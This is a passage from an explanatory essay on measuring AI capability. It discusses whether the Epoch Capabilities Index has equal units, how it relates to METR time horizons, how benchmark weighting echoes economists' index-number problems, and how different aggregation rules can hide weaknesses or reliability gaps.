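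Ho and colleagues expected scores to rise in a roughly straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is much too easy or too hard for a model. They used the logistic curve as a smooth approximation to this and didn't derive it from a theory of AI. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well. Its R² (the share of the variance in scores that a fit explains) was 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve, but two other measures of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve.

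But the two curves imply different capability gaps between models. On the straight line, a rise from 27% to 50% is 3.3 times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

With enough data, one curve can prove a better fit than another. Elo ratings, which predict the results of chess games from the gap between two players' ratings, originally used a bell curve. Chess organisations switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. Such curves differ most at the extremes, where AI benchmark scores are very noisy, so Lewis doubts that the available scores can show which curve fits better for the ECI.

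He considers this a minor problem, because the choice of curve mainly affects the distances between models that are close together. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of ECI scores. But this correlation isn't evidence that ECI has equal units, because ranks don't have equal units either. A company could climb a hundred places by releasing one improvement as a hundred small upgrades.

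The assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark matters more. If half the questions on a benchmark were easy and the other half extremely hard, models of very different capability would all score about 50%. The benchmark's true curve would then have a long flat stretch, which a logistic curve can't reproduce. Unless other benchmarks separated these models, the ECI would place them too close together.

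The equation also relies on this assumption to distinguish changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks. If AI progress slowed down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models might still master new benchmarks as quickly as ever. The equation could still detect the slowdown, because the newer benchmarks would have steeper slopes, but slopes are comparable only between curves of the same shape.

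If the curves can have any rising shape, the scores fit every order-preserving transformation of capability equally well. Even with logistic curves, there is more than one natural way to write the scale. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, let x = e^C and d = e^D. Then

σ(C − D) = x/(x + d)

The C and x scales give the same predicted score for every model. Doubling x doubles the odds of success, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The founding paper's growth of 0.55 units a year on C becomes growth of 73% a year on x, so a straight line turns into an exponential curve. Because the predictions stay the same, the choice between C and x is a convention.

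### What an interval scale costs

The ECI equation closely resembles those of item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. The strongest claim to equal units in that field comes from the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives every question the same slope:

logarithm of the odds of success = C − D

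If two models answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out when we compare their odds of success. Suppose model A is one unit more capable than model B. On one question their chances of success are 73% and 50%, and on a harder one 27% and 12%. A's odds are 2.7 times B's on both questions, as they would be on any other. A unit therefore has the same meaning everywhere on the scale. Elo ratings have the same property, since a player who is 100 points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of 64% at any level of play.

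When questions have different slopes, a one-unit lead in ability no longer multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. On a question with a slope of 2, a one-unit lead over B makes A's odds 7.4 times B's. As Lewis puts it, questions with different slopes measure ability in different units.

A Rasch version of the ECI would therefore need benchmarks with nearly equal discriminations. Benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so researchers would have to discard many benchmarks. Selecting benchmarks that fit the model would also make the good fit circular, so researchers would need separate evidence that the scale works.

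Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering questions correctly. In Lewis's maths test example, the person who gets six out of ten questions right has 2.25 times the odds of the person who gets four right, but isn't 2.25 times as good at maths. The model also doesn't determine whether capability grows like the odds or like their logarithm.

Nonparametric methods such as Mokken scaling require only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, so the curve relating the two can have a different shape for each question. These methods can test whether a single ordering by ability fits the answers, and they can use questions that the Rasch model would reject. But they can't measure how far apart two abilities are, because any transformation of the scale that preserves the order is equally valid.

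According to Lewis, the psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities, with differences of definite sizes, and build this assumption into their models without testing it.

In one argument, Michell imagines questions that discriminate perfectly, so that every model above a question's difficulty answers it correctly and every model below it fails. Ten such questions would sort the models into eleven ordered groups but would provide no information about the distances between them. A Rasch scale gets those distances from occasional failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones, so, oddly, it would lose its units as the questions came to discriminate better.

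One could reply that sharper questions don't necessarily make a better test. An all-or-nothing question shows only whether a model is above or below a threshold, while a question whose chance of a correct answer rises gradually with ability gives more information. But this reply works only if the randomness in a model's answers is part of how ability shows itself. If the randomness comes from measurement error, the units depend on that error.

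### A precedent from school tests

Education researchers have long faced the same problem in measuring how much children learn. Vertical scaling links the tests for successive school years into one scale, much as the ECI links benchmarks. Depending on the scaling method, children's progress can seem to speed up or level off as they get older, and there is little evidence about which is right.

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, measured how much unequal units can affect a conclusion. They studied the gap in average reading scores between Black and white children in the United States, which other researchers had found to widen in the first years of school. A child who has mastered one more skill than another is ahead, but that skill might be reciting the alphabet or reading, so equal steps in the score need not be equally important.

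Bond and Lang looked for order-preserving transformations that would make the gap grow as much or as little as possible. They used the Peabody Individual Achievement Test and the reading test from a national study of young children. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations of each year's scores.

| Test | Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
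| Peabody | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Peabody | Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |
| National study | Published | 0.40 | About 0.75 | About +0.35 |
| National study | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| National study | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 | +0.62 |

The two extreme Peabody scales look like staircases, with almost no difference between scores on the same step, and Bond and Lang consider them implausible. But the transformations for the national study are smooth. That study already used item response theory to put all the years on one scale, and the uncertainty remained.

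They then tried to choose a scale by a sensible rule. For the Peabody test, they looked for the smooth scale that best matched the results of a vocabulary test the children took before starting school. This raised the correlation between the two tests only from 0.32 to 0.35, but it reversed the trend in the gap, which now shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19.

Another solution is to link scores to something that matters outside the test. Bond and Lang, in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the black-white gap was large but roughly constant from year to year. Penney (2017), in *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, proposes a way to standardise scores that gives the same result after any order-preserving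 transformation of the scores. The method yields equal units only under further assumptions, which Penney describes as fairly weak.

### A straight line and an exponential

METR's time horizon also links scores to something outside the test, namely how long people take over the same tasks. Fithian calls this the key idea of the method. Ho and colleagues compared it with their own scale, using about 60% of the models with both measurements to estimate the relationship and the rest to check it. With the horizon in minutes, they found

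horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. Converted to the published index, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points, close to the 5 that Epoch AI reported.

Under this formula, growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so it doubles about every four months, as a footnote in the paper states. The main text gives five months, which matches growth of 0.45 units a year, the lower end of the 95% interval. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A doubling time of 131 days amounts to a 6.9-fold increase each year.

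If capability starts at GPT-4's 1.60 and rises by 0.55 a year, it reaches 2.15, 2.70 and 3.25 over the next three years. The formula converts these four values to horizons of 4 minutes, 29 minutes, 3.6 hours and 28 hours. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

Forecasts differ just as much. Ho and colleagues' projected gain of 1.65 units by October 2028 would make the horizon about 440 times as long. They predict a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An error of 0.1 units in capability changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

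The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the difference.

| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 426 minutes, more than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5 |
| Logarithm of the horizon | 8.2 doublings from one minute | 9.5 doublings | 1.3 doublings |
| ECI, 1 September 2026 data | 150.0 | 155.0 | 5 points, a quarter of the step from the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 |

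Lewis uses this example to argue that capability does not grow in proportion to the horizon. If it did, one model update would have been a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI.

The estimates are uncertain. In METR's revised results, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 is about 670 minutes, 2.3 times the central estimate. On a stricter horizon, which requires success on 80% of tasks, the step was only 40% as large as all the growth before it. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models, because if a quantity doubles every few months, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

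The logarithm is already part of METR's method. For a task that takes a person time t and a model with horizon h, METR's curve is

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

This is the ECI equation with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. METR measures difficulty by human time, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the scores. But both apply a logistic curve to the difference between capability and difficulty, so it is not surprising that log h rises in a roughly straight line with the ECI.

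Lewis suggests that the exponential growth of horizons has more to do with how long people take on tasks than with how AI improves. The time people need may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady progress through harder tasks would make the horizon grow exponentially. Research on human response times supports this. Completion times typically vary by multiples, with a more able person finishing in some fraction of the time others need.

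METR found that its own engineers completed maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to measure how long the tasks took. A task is therefore a "two-hour task" only for people with a certain level of skill and experience.

Another possible explanation, besides Lewis's, is that time is the right measure and our sense of ability understates large differences, as our sense of loudness does. If we care about how much uninterrupted work a model can take over, a model with twice the time horizon may really be about twice as good, and the steps that look absurdly large may be accurate.

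Fitting a different curve to horizons in minutes doesn't avoid the problem. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's estimates and finds that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. It also treats continued exponential growth as plausible, since the data alone could not rule out either curve. The longest horizons rose from under five hours in November 2025 to more than 16 hours by May 2026, so growth in minutes did not peak in June 2025.

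Whether growth has a fastest point also depends on the scale. The logarithm of the same S-shaped curve grows ever more slowly from the start, so on a logarithmic scale there would have been no turning point in 2025.

### Reasons to prefer some scales to others

Some transformations are still more reasonable than others. Lewis grants that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in its 250th power, a scale on which the latest model would account for nearly all of history's progress. People can often compare differences they can't measure. For example, most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do.

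Intuition is less helpful for choosing between moderate transformations. When Ho and colleagues included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore 1.6 times the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and they describe it as possibly twice as large. Many people, however, had found the earlier jump more impressive.

Ho and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the second jump came in smaller steps. The other is that the scores of the oldest models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis replies that there may be nothing to explain, since the distances come from the model's assumptions. Taking the logarithm of the three scores makes the jumps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. Measured in minutes of time horizon, the second jump is about 30 times the first.

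A better argument for the ECI is that it has simple relationships with other measures. It is roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon and, within a family of models, in the logarithm of training compute. In three families of Llama models, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 units on average (range 0.28 to 0.46). The ECI frontier has also risen fairly steadily over time, although the equation contains no dates. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to be linear in AI progress, because it draws on more varied data.

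These relationships rule out scales that would make simple patterns complicated. They don't rule out exponential scales, because a straight line between two logarithms becomes a power law, which is also simple, when both measures are exponentiated. Computing power has a true zero and equal units, so someone could just as easily count each tenfold increase as ten times the capability instead of one more step. The ECI and the time horizon also aren't fully independent, since both rely on logistic curves.

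Treating ECI units as equal is therefore a reasonable convention with some empirical support. Epoch AI cautions, however, that other things people care about may not scale linearly with ECI points.

Thermometry once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, so two thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between. Early scientists could not tell which was right without already having a correct temperature scale. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang traces how they solved this over a long period by improving their theories and instruments together.

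AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in trying to establish equal units. They can reset a model, test it as often as they like and change one part of it at a time. But as Lewis points out, thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas one AI measure grows linearly and another exponentially. AI also has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling of water.

Even the temperature scale is partly a choice. A reader replying to Lewis's essay notes that one could treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvins as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. Physicists prefer the ordinary kelvin scale because it fits a successful theory of heat, and no comparable theory exists for AI capability.

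In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to give a scale of difficulty a theoretical basis. The test asks models to continue sequences, such as a list of countries in a certain order. Each sequence follows a hidden rule. The sequence's difficulty, in bits, is the length of the shortest known description of the rule plus the base-2 logarithm of the computation needed to run it. A small language model determines the lengths by giving shorter codes to more predictable descriptions. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend on how many people or models have solved the problem, and the scale has a true zero.

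Among the 12 models tested, ability in bits correlated at 0.76 with the ECI. This suggests the two scales order models similarly, but it doesn't show that equal ECI gains correspond to equal gains in bits. The test also covers only one kind of problem. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the rule, so someone must still decide whether a ten-bit gain is an improvement of ten units or a factor of 1,024.

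## The index number problem: growth that depends on the weights

Even if all abilities were measured in equal units, they could improve at different speeds, and the growth rate of an index combining them would then depend on how much weight each one gets. Economists have faced the same difficulty for over a century when measuring a country's output, and they call it the index number problem.

### Three growth rates from the same figures

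Suppose that AI systems do two kinds of paid work, coding and writing.

| | Tasks, year 1 | Tasks, year 2 | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Writing | 50 | 60 | 2 | 2 |

Coding grew by 700% and writing by 20%. Total spending rose from 200 to 280, or by 40%, but this figure mixes the increase in work with the fall in the price of coding. To measure the work alone, economists value both years' tasks at the same prices. Let p₀ and q₀ be the prices and quantities of the first year, p₁ and q₁ those of the second, and Σ the sum over both kinds of work. The three best-known quantity indices are

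Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = 920/200 = 4.60

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = 280/120 = 2.33

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = 3.28

Output therefore grew by 360% at first-year prices, 133% at second-year prices and 228% by Fisher's formula. The first two figures are weighted averages of 700% and 20%. At first-year prices, coding made up half the value of the first year's work, so the average is (700 + 20)/2, or 360%. At second-year prices, coding made up only a sixth, so the average falls to 133%.

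Irving Fisher compared many such formulas in *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922) and called the third one "ideal". Applied to prices instead of quantities, it gives 0.427 in this example, and 0.427 × 3.28 is 1.40, which matches the 40% rise in spending, as one of Fisher's tests requires. But it fails another of his tests, which requires growth from year 1 to year 3 to equal growth from year 1 to year 2 multiplied by growth from year 2 to year 3. O'Donnell (2026), in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, credits Swamy and Eichhorn with later showing that no formula can pass all of Fisher's tests.

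### Why prices serve as weights

Economists use prices as weights because, under some assumptions, prices show how much buyers value a little more of each product. Well-informed buyers who all face the same prices and can buy as much as they like will keep buying coding tasks until one more is worth only its price to them. In the example, one more coding task was worth as much as five writing tasks in the first year but only one in the second. Each year's prices are accurate for that year.

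In 1974, Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy showed that buyers' preferences imply a single true quantity index only if, at given prices, people buy everything in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Otherwise the index depends on which standard of living serves as the reference. Two years later, Erwin Diewert justified Fisher's formula by showing that it is exactly right for a family of preferences flexible enough to approximate any smooth preferences around a given point. O'Donnell replies that this approximation is only local, so it doesn't guarantee that comparisons among many years will be consistent with one another.

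Growth usually looks faster when output is valued at old prices. This is called the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied Soviet machinery output around 1950. It occurs because people tend to buy much more of whatever has become cheap, and old prices value those purchases at the earlier, higher price. In the example, first-year prices count each of the 70 additional coding tasks at 10, although buyers in the second year paid 2.

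The effect reverses if demand pushes up price and quantity together. Suppose two products start with equal prices and quantities, then the first one's price and quantity both quadruple while the second one's stay the same. Growth is 150% at old prices and 240% at new ones. In AI, prices have fallen steeply while use has grown rapidly, so old prices will usually give the higher rate.

### Chaining and the path taken

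Over a long period, neither the first year's prices nor the last year's represent the years between. Statisticians therefore often chain an index. They calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years from those two years' prices and multiply the results. The United States measures real GDP with a chained Fisher index, partly because computers became so much cheaper that fixed prices distorted the total. Landefeld and colleagues argued in 1995 that fixed weights overstate growth after the base year and understate growth before it.

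A chained index has a different flaw, which is that its comparison of two years can depend on what happened in the years between them. O'Donnell shows this with data for four firms, treated as four successive years. The last column gives chained output relative to year 1.

| Year | Price of A | Price of B | Quantity of A | Quantity of B | Chained Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
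| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.23 |

Both quantities tripled between year 1 and year 4, so output tripled, and a direct comparison of the two years gives 3 by all three formulas. The chained index gives 5.23 because it counts the rise in product A's quantity while A was becoming expensive and the later fall while A was cheap.

O'Donnell calls an index "proper" if it meets six conditions. For example, the index must triple when every quantity triples, and the growth factors for two consecutive periods must multiply to give the growth factor for the whole span. An index meets all six if it uses one fixed rule, such as a sum with constant weights, to total each year's quantities and then divides one year's total by another's. The weights can come from average prices, or from a principal component analysis if there are no prices.

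This rules out contradictions, but it doesn't determine which weights to use. In O'Donnell's example, growth from year 1 to year 2 ranges from 100% to 200% across seven proper indices. Fisher thought constant weights were theoretically wrong, and the economist Ragnar Frisch called them "absurd" for comparisons between distant periods. O'Donnell answers that a quantity index isn't supposed to follow changes in value. That defends constant weights against the charge of bias, but an analyst still has to decide whether, for the whole period, a coding task should count as much as five writing tasks or only one.

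### Where benchmark weights come from

Benchmarks have no prices, so makers of composite indices need another source of weights. The simplest choice is to weight everything equally. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that groups nine tests into four categories, with each category counting for 25%. The result of equal weighting depends on how the tests are grouped, since splitting coding into two categories would raise its total share from 25% to 40%. The weights have also changed with the company's priorities. They were equal in January 2026, shifted towards agentic work in June, and became equal again in October.

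For the ECI, the weights follow from the statistics. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark its own slope, α, and its own amount of noise, s. If μ is a model's expected score, the benchmark's influence on that model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to

α²μ(1 − μ)/s²

WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If both benchmarks were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence on the ECI score of a model that scores 50% on both. The weights also change as models improve, because a benchmark on which a model scores 95% has about a fifth of the influence it would have at 50%.

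Data coverage also acts as a weight, because only the benchmarks a model has taken can affect its score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, 13 of which Epoch runs itself. Six of those 13 are mathematics tests, including old and new versions of two parts of FrontierMath. If most models have results on these tests but only a few have results on tests of office work, mathematics will have more influence than its share of the full list suggests.

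These weights don't depend on how useful an ability is. A steep, precise test of a trivial skill would count for more than a noisy test of a valuable one. This weighting is sensible for placing a model on a single scale, but hard to defend as a measure of what matters. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions Epoch AI's plan to let users choose their own benchmarks and see the resulting "rebasings", a term economists use for changing an index's base year.

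A third source of weights is the work people do. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for six fields, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in real tasks. They draw on a classification of work activities like the one in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Three of the tests show how much the weights vary:

| Field | HLE-Diamond (reasoning) | AutomationBench-AA (business apps) | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) |
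|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Strategy and operations | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Legal | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Healthcare and medical | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Engineering | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Economics | 25% | 0% | 30% |

If models improved only at reasoning, the economics index would rise and the strategy index would not change. These weights are closer to those an economist would use than the other two kinds, because they reflect what people use. But how often people use something doesn't measure its value. A lawyer may spend most of the week on routine documents and one hour on the argument that decides the case.

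### When a change of weights reverses the trend

Different weights can change whether progress appears to have sped up. This example applies Artificial Analysis's weights from January and June 2026 to invented gains.

| Category | January weight | June weight | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 25% | 34% | 4 | 14 |
| Coding | 25% | 24% | 8 | 8 |
| Scientific reasoning | 25% | 24% | 8 | 8 |
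| General | 25% | 18% | 16 | 4 |
| **Index, January weights** | | | **9.0** | **8.5** |
| **Index, June weights** | | | **8.1** | **9.3** |

Progress slowed slightly with the January weights but sped up by 15% with the June weights. Both sets are reasonable, and one company used both within six months.

Such a reversal can happen only if the two years' overall gains are fairly close and the mix of gains differs. If every category had gained more in the second year, no set of positive weights could make the first year look faster. A modest change of weights has a limited effect on most scores. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the model Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with an equally weighted total of 26.0. Applying the June weights to the corresponding categories would raise the total only to 27.2,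 even though the model's scores vary widely between categories.

Changing the tests has a much larger effect than changing the weights. When Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 on the old version to 50 or below on the new one, VentureBeat reported. The blogger datamager noticed that the index's top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 by the time of GPT-5.6, although the best models had clearly improved. A long trend from such an index requires linking the versions, much as statisticians chain years, and the result can depend on where the links fall. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. The ECI avoids the linking problem by estimating all models together. Within one set of estimates, the gains from model A to model B and from B to C always add up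 to the gain from A to C.

### Putting a value on AI output

Some economists have tried to measure AI with prices instead of benchmark weights. The classic precedent is William Nordhaus's 1990s study of lighting. Ordinary price indices followed the prices of lamps and fuel, but each new kind of lamp gave far more light for the money. Nordhaus measured the price of light itself and found that conventional methods had overstated the growth in that price by a factor of roughly a thousand over two centuries. He could do this because light has a physical unit, the lumen-hour, with a true zero.

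*Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), applies a similar idea to AI. They first estimated US spending on AI computing from data centres' electricity use and chip rental prices. Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or by about 144% a year. They then asked how much more AI output each dollar bought.

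For inference (running finished models), they used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by performance, took the cheapest price in each tier, and combined the monthly changes in a chained Fisher index. The price of a token, a fragment of text about three quarters of a word long, fell about 97% a year within tiers. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of comparable output fell 94%, or about 16-fold. For training, they used an earlier estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year.

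On these figures, inference output grew by 3,798% in 2024 and training output by 782%. Korinek and McKelvey put total AI output growth at 2,290%, the simple average of the two. They had little data on how developers divide computing power between inference and training, so they assumed an even split.

Even here, the total depends on the formula and the assumed split of spending. Weighting the growth rates by first-year shares of spending gives a Laspeyres index. With the same data and the same even split in both years, a Paasche index gives growth of about 1,340% and a Fisher index about 1,750%. If training had taken 70% of spending in both years, the Laspeyres figure would be about 1,690%. All of these figures show very large growth, but they differ by more than the growth in spending.

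Korinek and McKelvey also estimated an "AI GDP", which adds the profit margin on AI services and subtracts electricity and labour bought from the rest of the economy. It grew by about 2,600% a year in real terms, measured with a chained Fisher index. They acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not translate into equal economic value. As an upper bound, they estimate that the gains in quality would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of them had passed straight into final goods.

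Most of the 2,290% growth in AI output reflects more computing and the falling price of abilities that models already had, so it doesn't mean that models became 24 times as capable. A new top tier enters the price index only the month after it appears, so an ability that nobody could buy before adds nothing at first. Economists call this the new goods problem. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's finding that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones.

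*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research in the US, combines prices with the ECI. It uses the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. The average of input and output prices fell by 24.5% a year, with a 95% interval from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. Dividing each price by the model's ECI score gives a fall of 38.5% a year, with an interval of 14% to 56%.

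Dividing price by score is not valid for an index with an arbitrary zero. In their data, the price of a million tokens fell from $9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $6 for GPT-5. Dividing by the published scores of 130 and 150 gives a quality-adjusted fall of 42%. In the founding paper's units, where the scores are 1.81 and 2.65, the fall is 54%. The draft's appendix also seems to use the published scores inconsistently, since its figures imply that GPT-5 scores 30% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice the actual gap.

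The result also depends on which models the index includes and how much weight each gets. Bontadini and colleagues gave six expensive launches a quarter of the normal weight and left out two models, including the very cheap DeepSeek R1. They present the index as a proof of concept. Brookings' *Counting AI* supports the general approach, suggesting that statistical agencies could use benchmark scores to adjust software price indices for quality.

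The two price studies differ so much mainly because they follow different products. Korinek and McKelvey hold performance roughly fixed and track the cheapest model that reaches it, so they need benchmark scores only to sort models into tiers. Bontadini and colleagues track the newest leading models, whose makers can charge a premium for being ahead. Prices have collapsed for a customer content with last year's performance, but have fallen much less for one who always wants the best model.

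Prices are imperfect weights for AI. Brookings points out that many AI services are free or bundled with other software, that their quality has many dimensions, and that there are few market transactions to infer prices from.

### When the weights hardly matter

The comparison with economics breaks down if a single dimension really drives every benchmark score. Suppose that general capability rises by ΔF in a year and that the score on benchmark j, measured on a scale with equal units, rises by λⱼΔF, where λⱼ is the benchmark's loading. An index with weights wⱼ then rises by

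ΔF × Σwⱼλⱼ

The sum Σwⱼλⱼ is the same every year. Changing the weights changes how much capability one point represents, but if capability rises twice as much in the second year as in the first, so does every index with positive weights. In the invented example, the gain for agents went from 4 to 14 while the gain for general ability went from 16 to 4, which can't happen if all the gains come from one dimension.

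Real benchmarks come closer to the one-dimensional case than coding and writing did in the economic example. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are high partly because the ECI uses those same benchmarks, and long time spans also raise them. They also describe differences between models, which may not match the gains from year to year, as the Flynn effect showed. Time horizons have grown far more slowly in self-driving than in software, so an index that covered both would depend heavily on its weights.

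How much the weights matter could also change. In Burnham's contingent world, reweighting makes little difference only while companies keep dividing their effort among separate skills in similar proportions. If a company moved most of its spending from mathematics to office work, the mix of gains would change, and the measured growth rate would then depend on how much weight each skill gets.

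## What a single capability score hides

Weights determine how much each ability counts in an index. The aggregation rule, the formula that combines the scores, determines whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An average lets strengths offset weaknesses, but many jobs do not, so an index can grow while the outcome people want does not improve.

### Averages, products and weakest links

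Suppose a job needs five skills, and a model's score on each skill is its chance of doing that part of the job correctly. One model scores 80% on all five skills, while another scores 100% on four and zero on the fifth, so both average 80%. If failures are independent, the first model completes 0.8⁵, or 33%, of jobs, and the second completes none.

Growth in the average is just as poor a guide to growth in the completion rate. When the even model's skills all rise from 60% to 70%, its completion rate rises from 8% to 17%. When they rise from 90% to 100%, its completion rate rises from 59% to 100%. If the uneven model's four working skills improve from 60% to 100%, its average rises from 48% to 80%, but it still finishes nothing.

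The right rule depends on how people use the model, so the average isn't wrong for everyone. If a person takes over the fifth skill, the uneven model does its share of every job perfectly, while the even model completes its share of only 41% of them (0.8⁴).

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, measured how much the rule matters. The scores came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had graded GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains, with 100% for the level of a well-educated adult. Fourati combined the domains with the generalised mean,

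Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Lower values of p penalise weaknesses more. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
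| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore either 31 points or zero, depending on how the same domain scores are combined. The stricter figures are low because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Fourati prefers the last row, but it also has a weakness. A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A replacement a hundred times smaller would have lowered GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 10%. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (10% to 18%, depending on the version). This match is weak support, because a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different rule. Fourati accepts that no single number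 can fully capture general intelligence.

In the ECI, strengths offset weaknesses, as they would in a plain average. A model that does much better than expected on one benchmark and much worse on another gets a capability score somewhere between what it would get from each benchmark alone.

### What drops out of the total

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field, and a system like AlphaGo would get no score, because the index requires results on at least four benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 is a milder case. It scored 164 overall, two points below GPT-6 Astra, but Lee reports that it led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A company looking for a programming assistant therefore had some reason to prefer it, despite its lower overall score.

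A dangerous ability can also grow faster than the index. If nine abilities improve by 2 points and hacking improves by 50, the average rises by only 6.8. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Its ECI score was just four points above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody could have inferred the ExploitBench result from that gain. It is less clear whether hacking generally improves faster than the index, since AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks before Claude Mythos were close to the pace the index implies.

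A success rate hides how reliable a model is because it counts failures on tasks the model can't do together with failures on tasks it does inconsistently. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran AI models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task was run three times, three of its five failures came from the one task it never solved. Another model could also succeed in 58 runs by failing once on each of five tasks. That would be better for a user who can check the results and try again, because every task would eventually get done. It would be worse for a user who can't check, because five tasks might go wrong instead of at most three.

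Reliability matters more for some uses than for others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, for which perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

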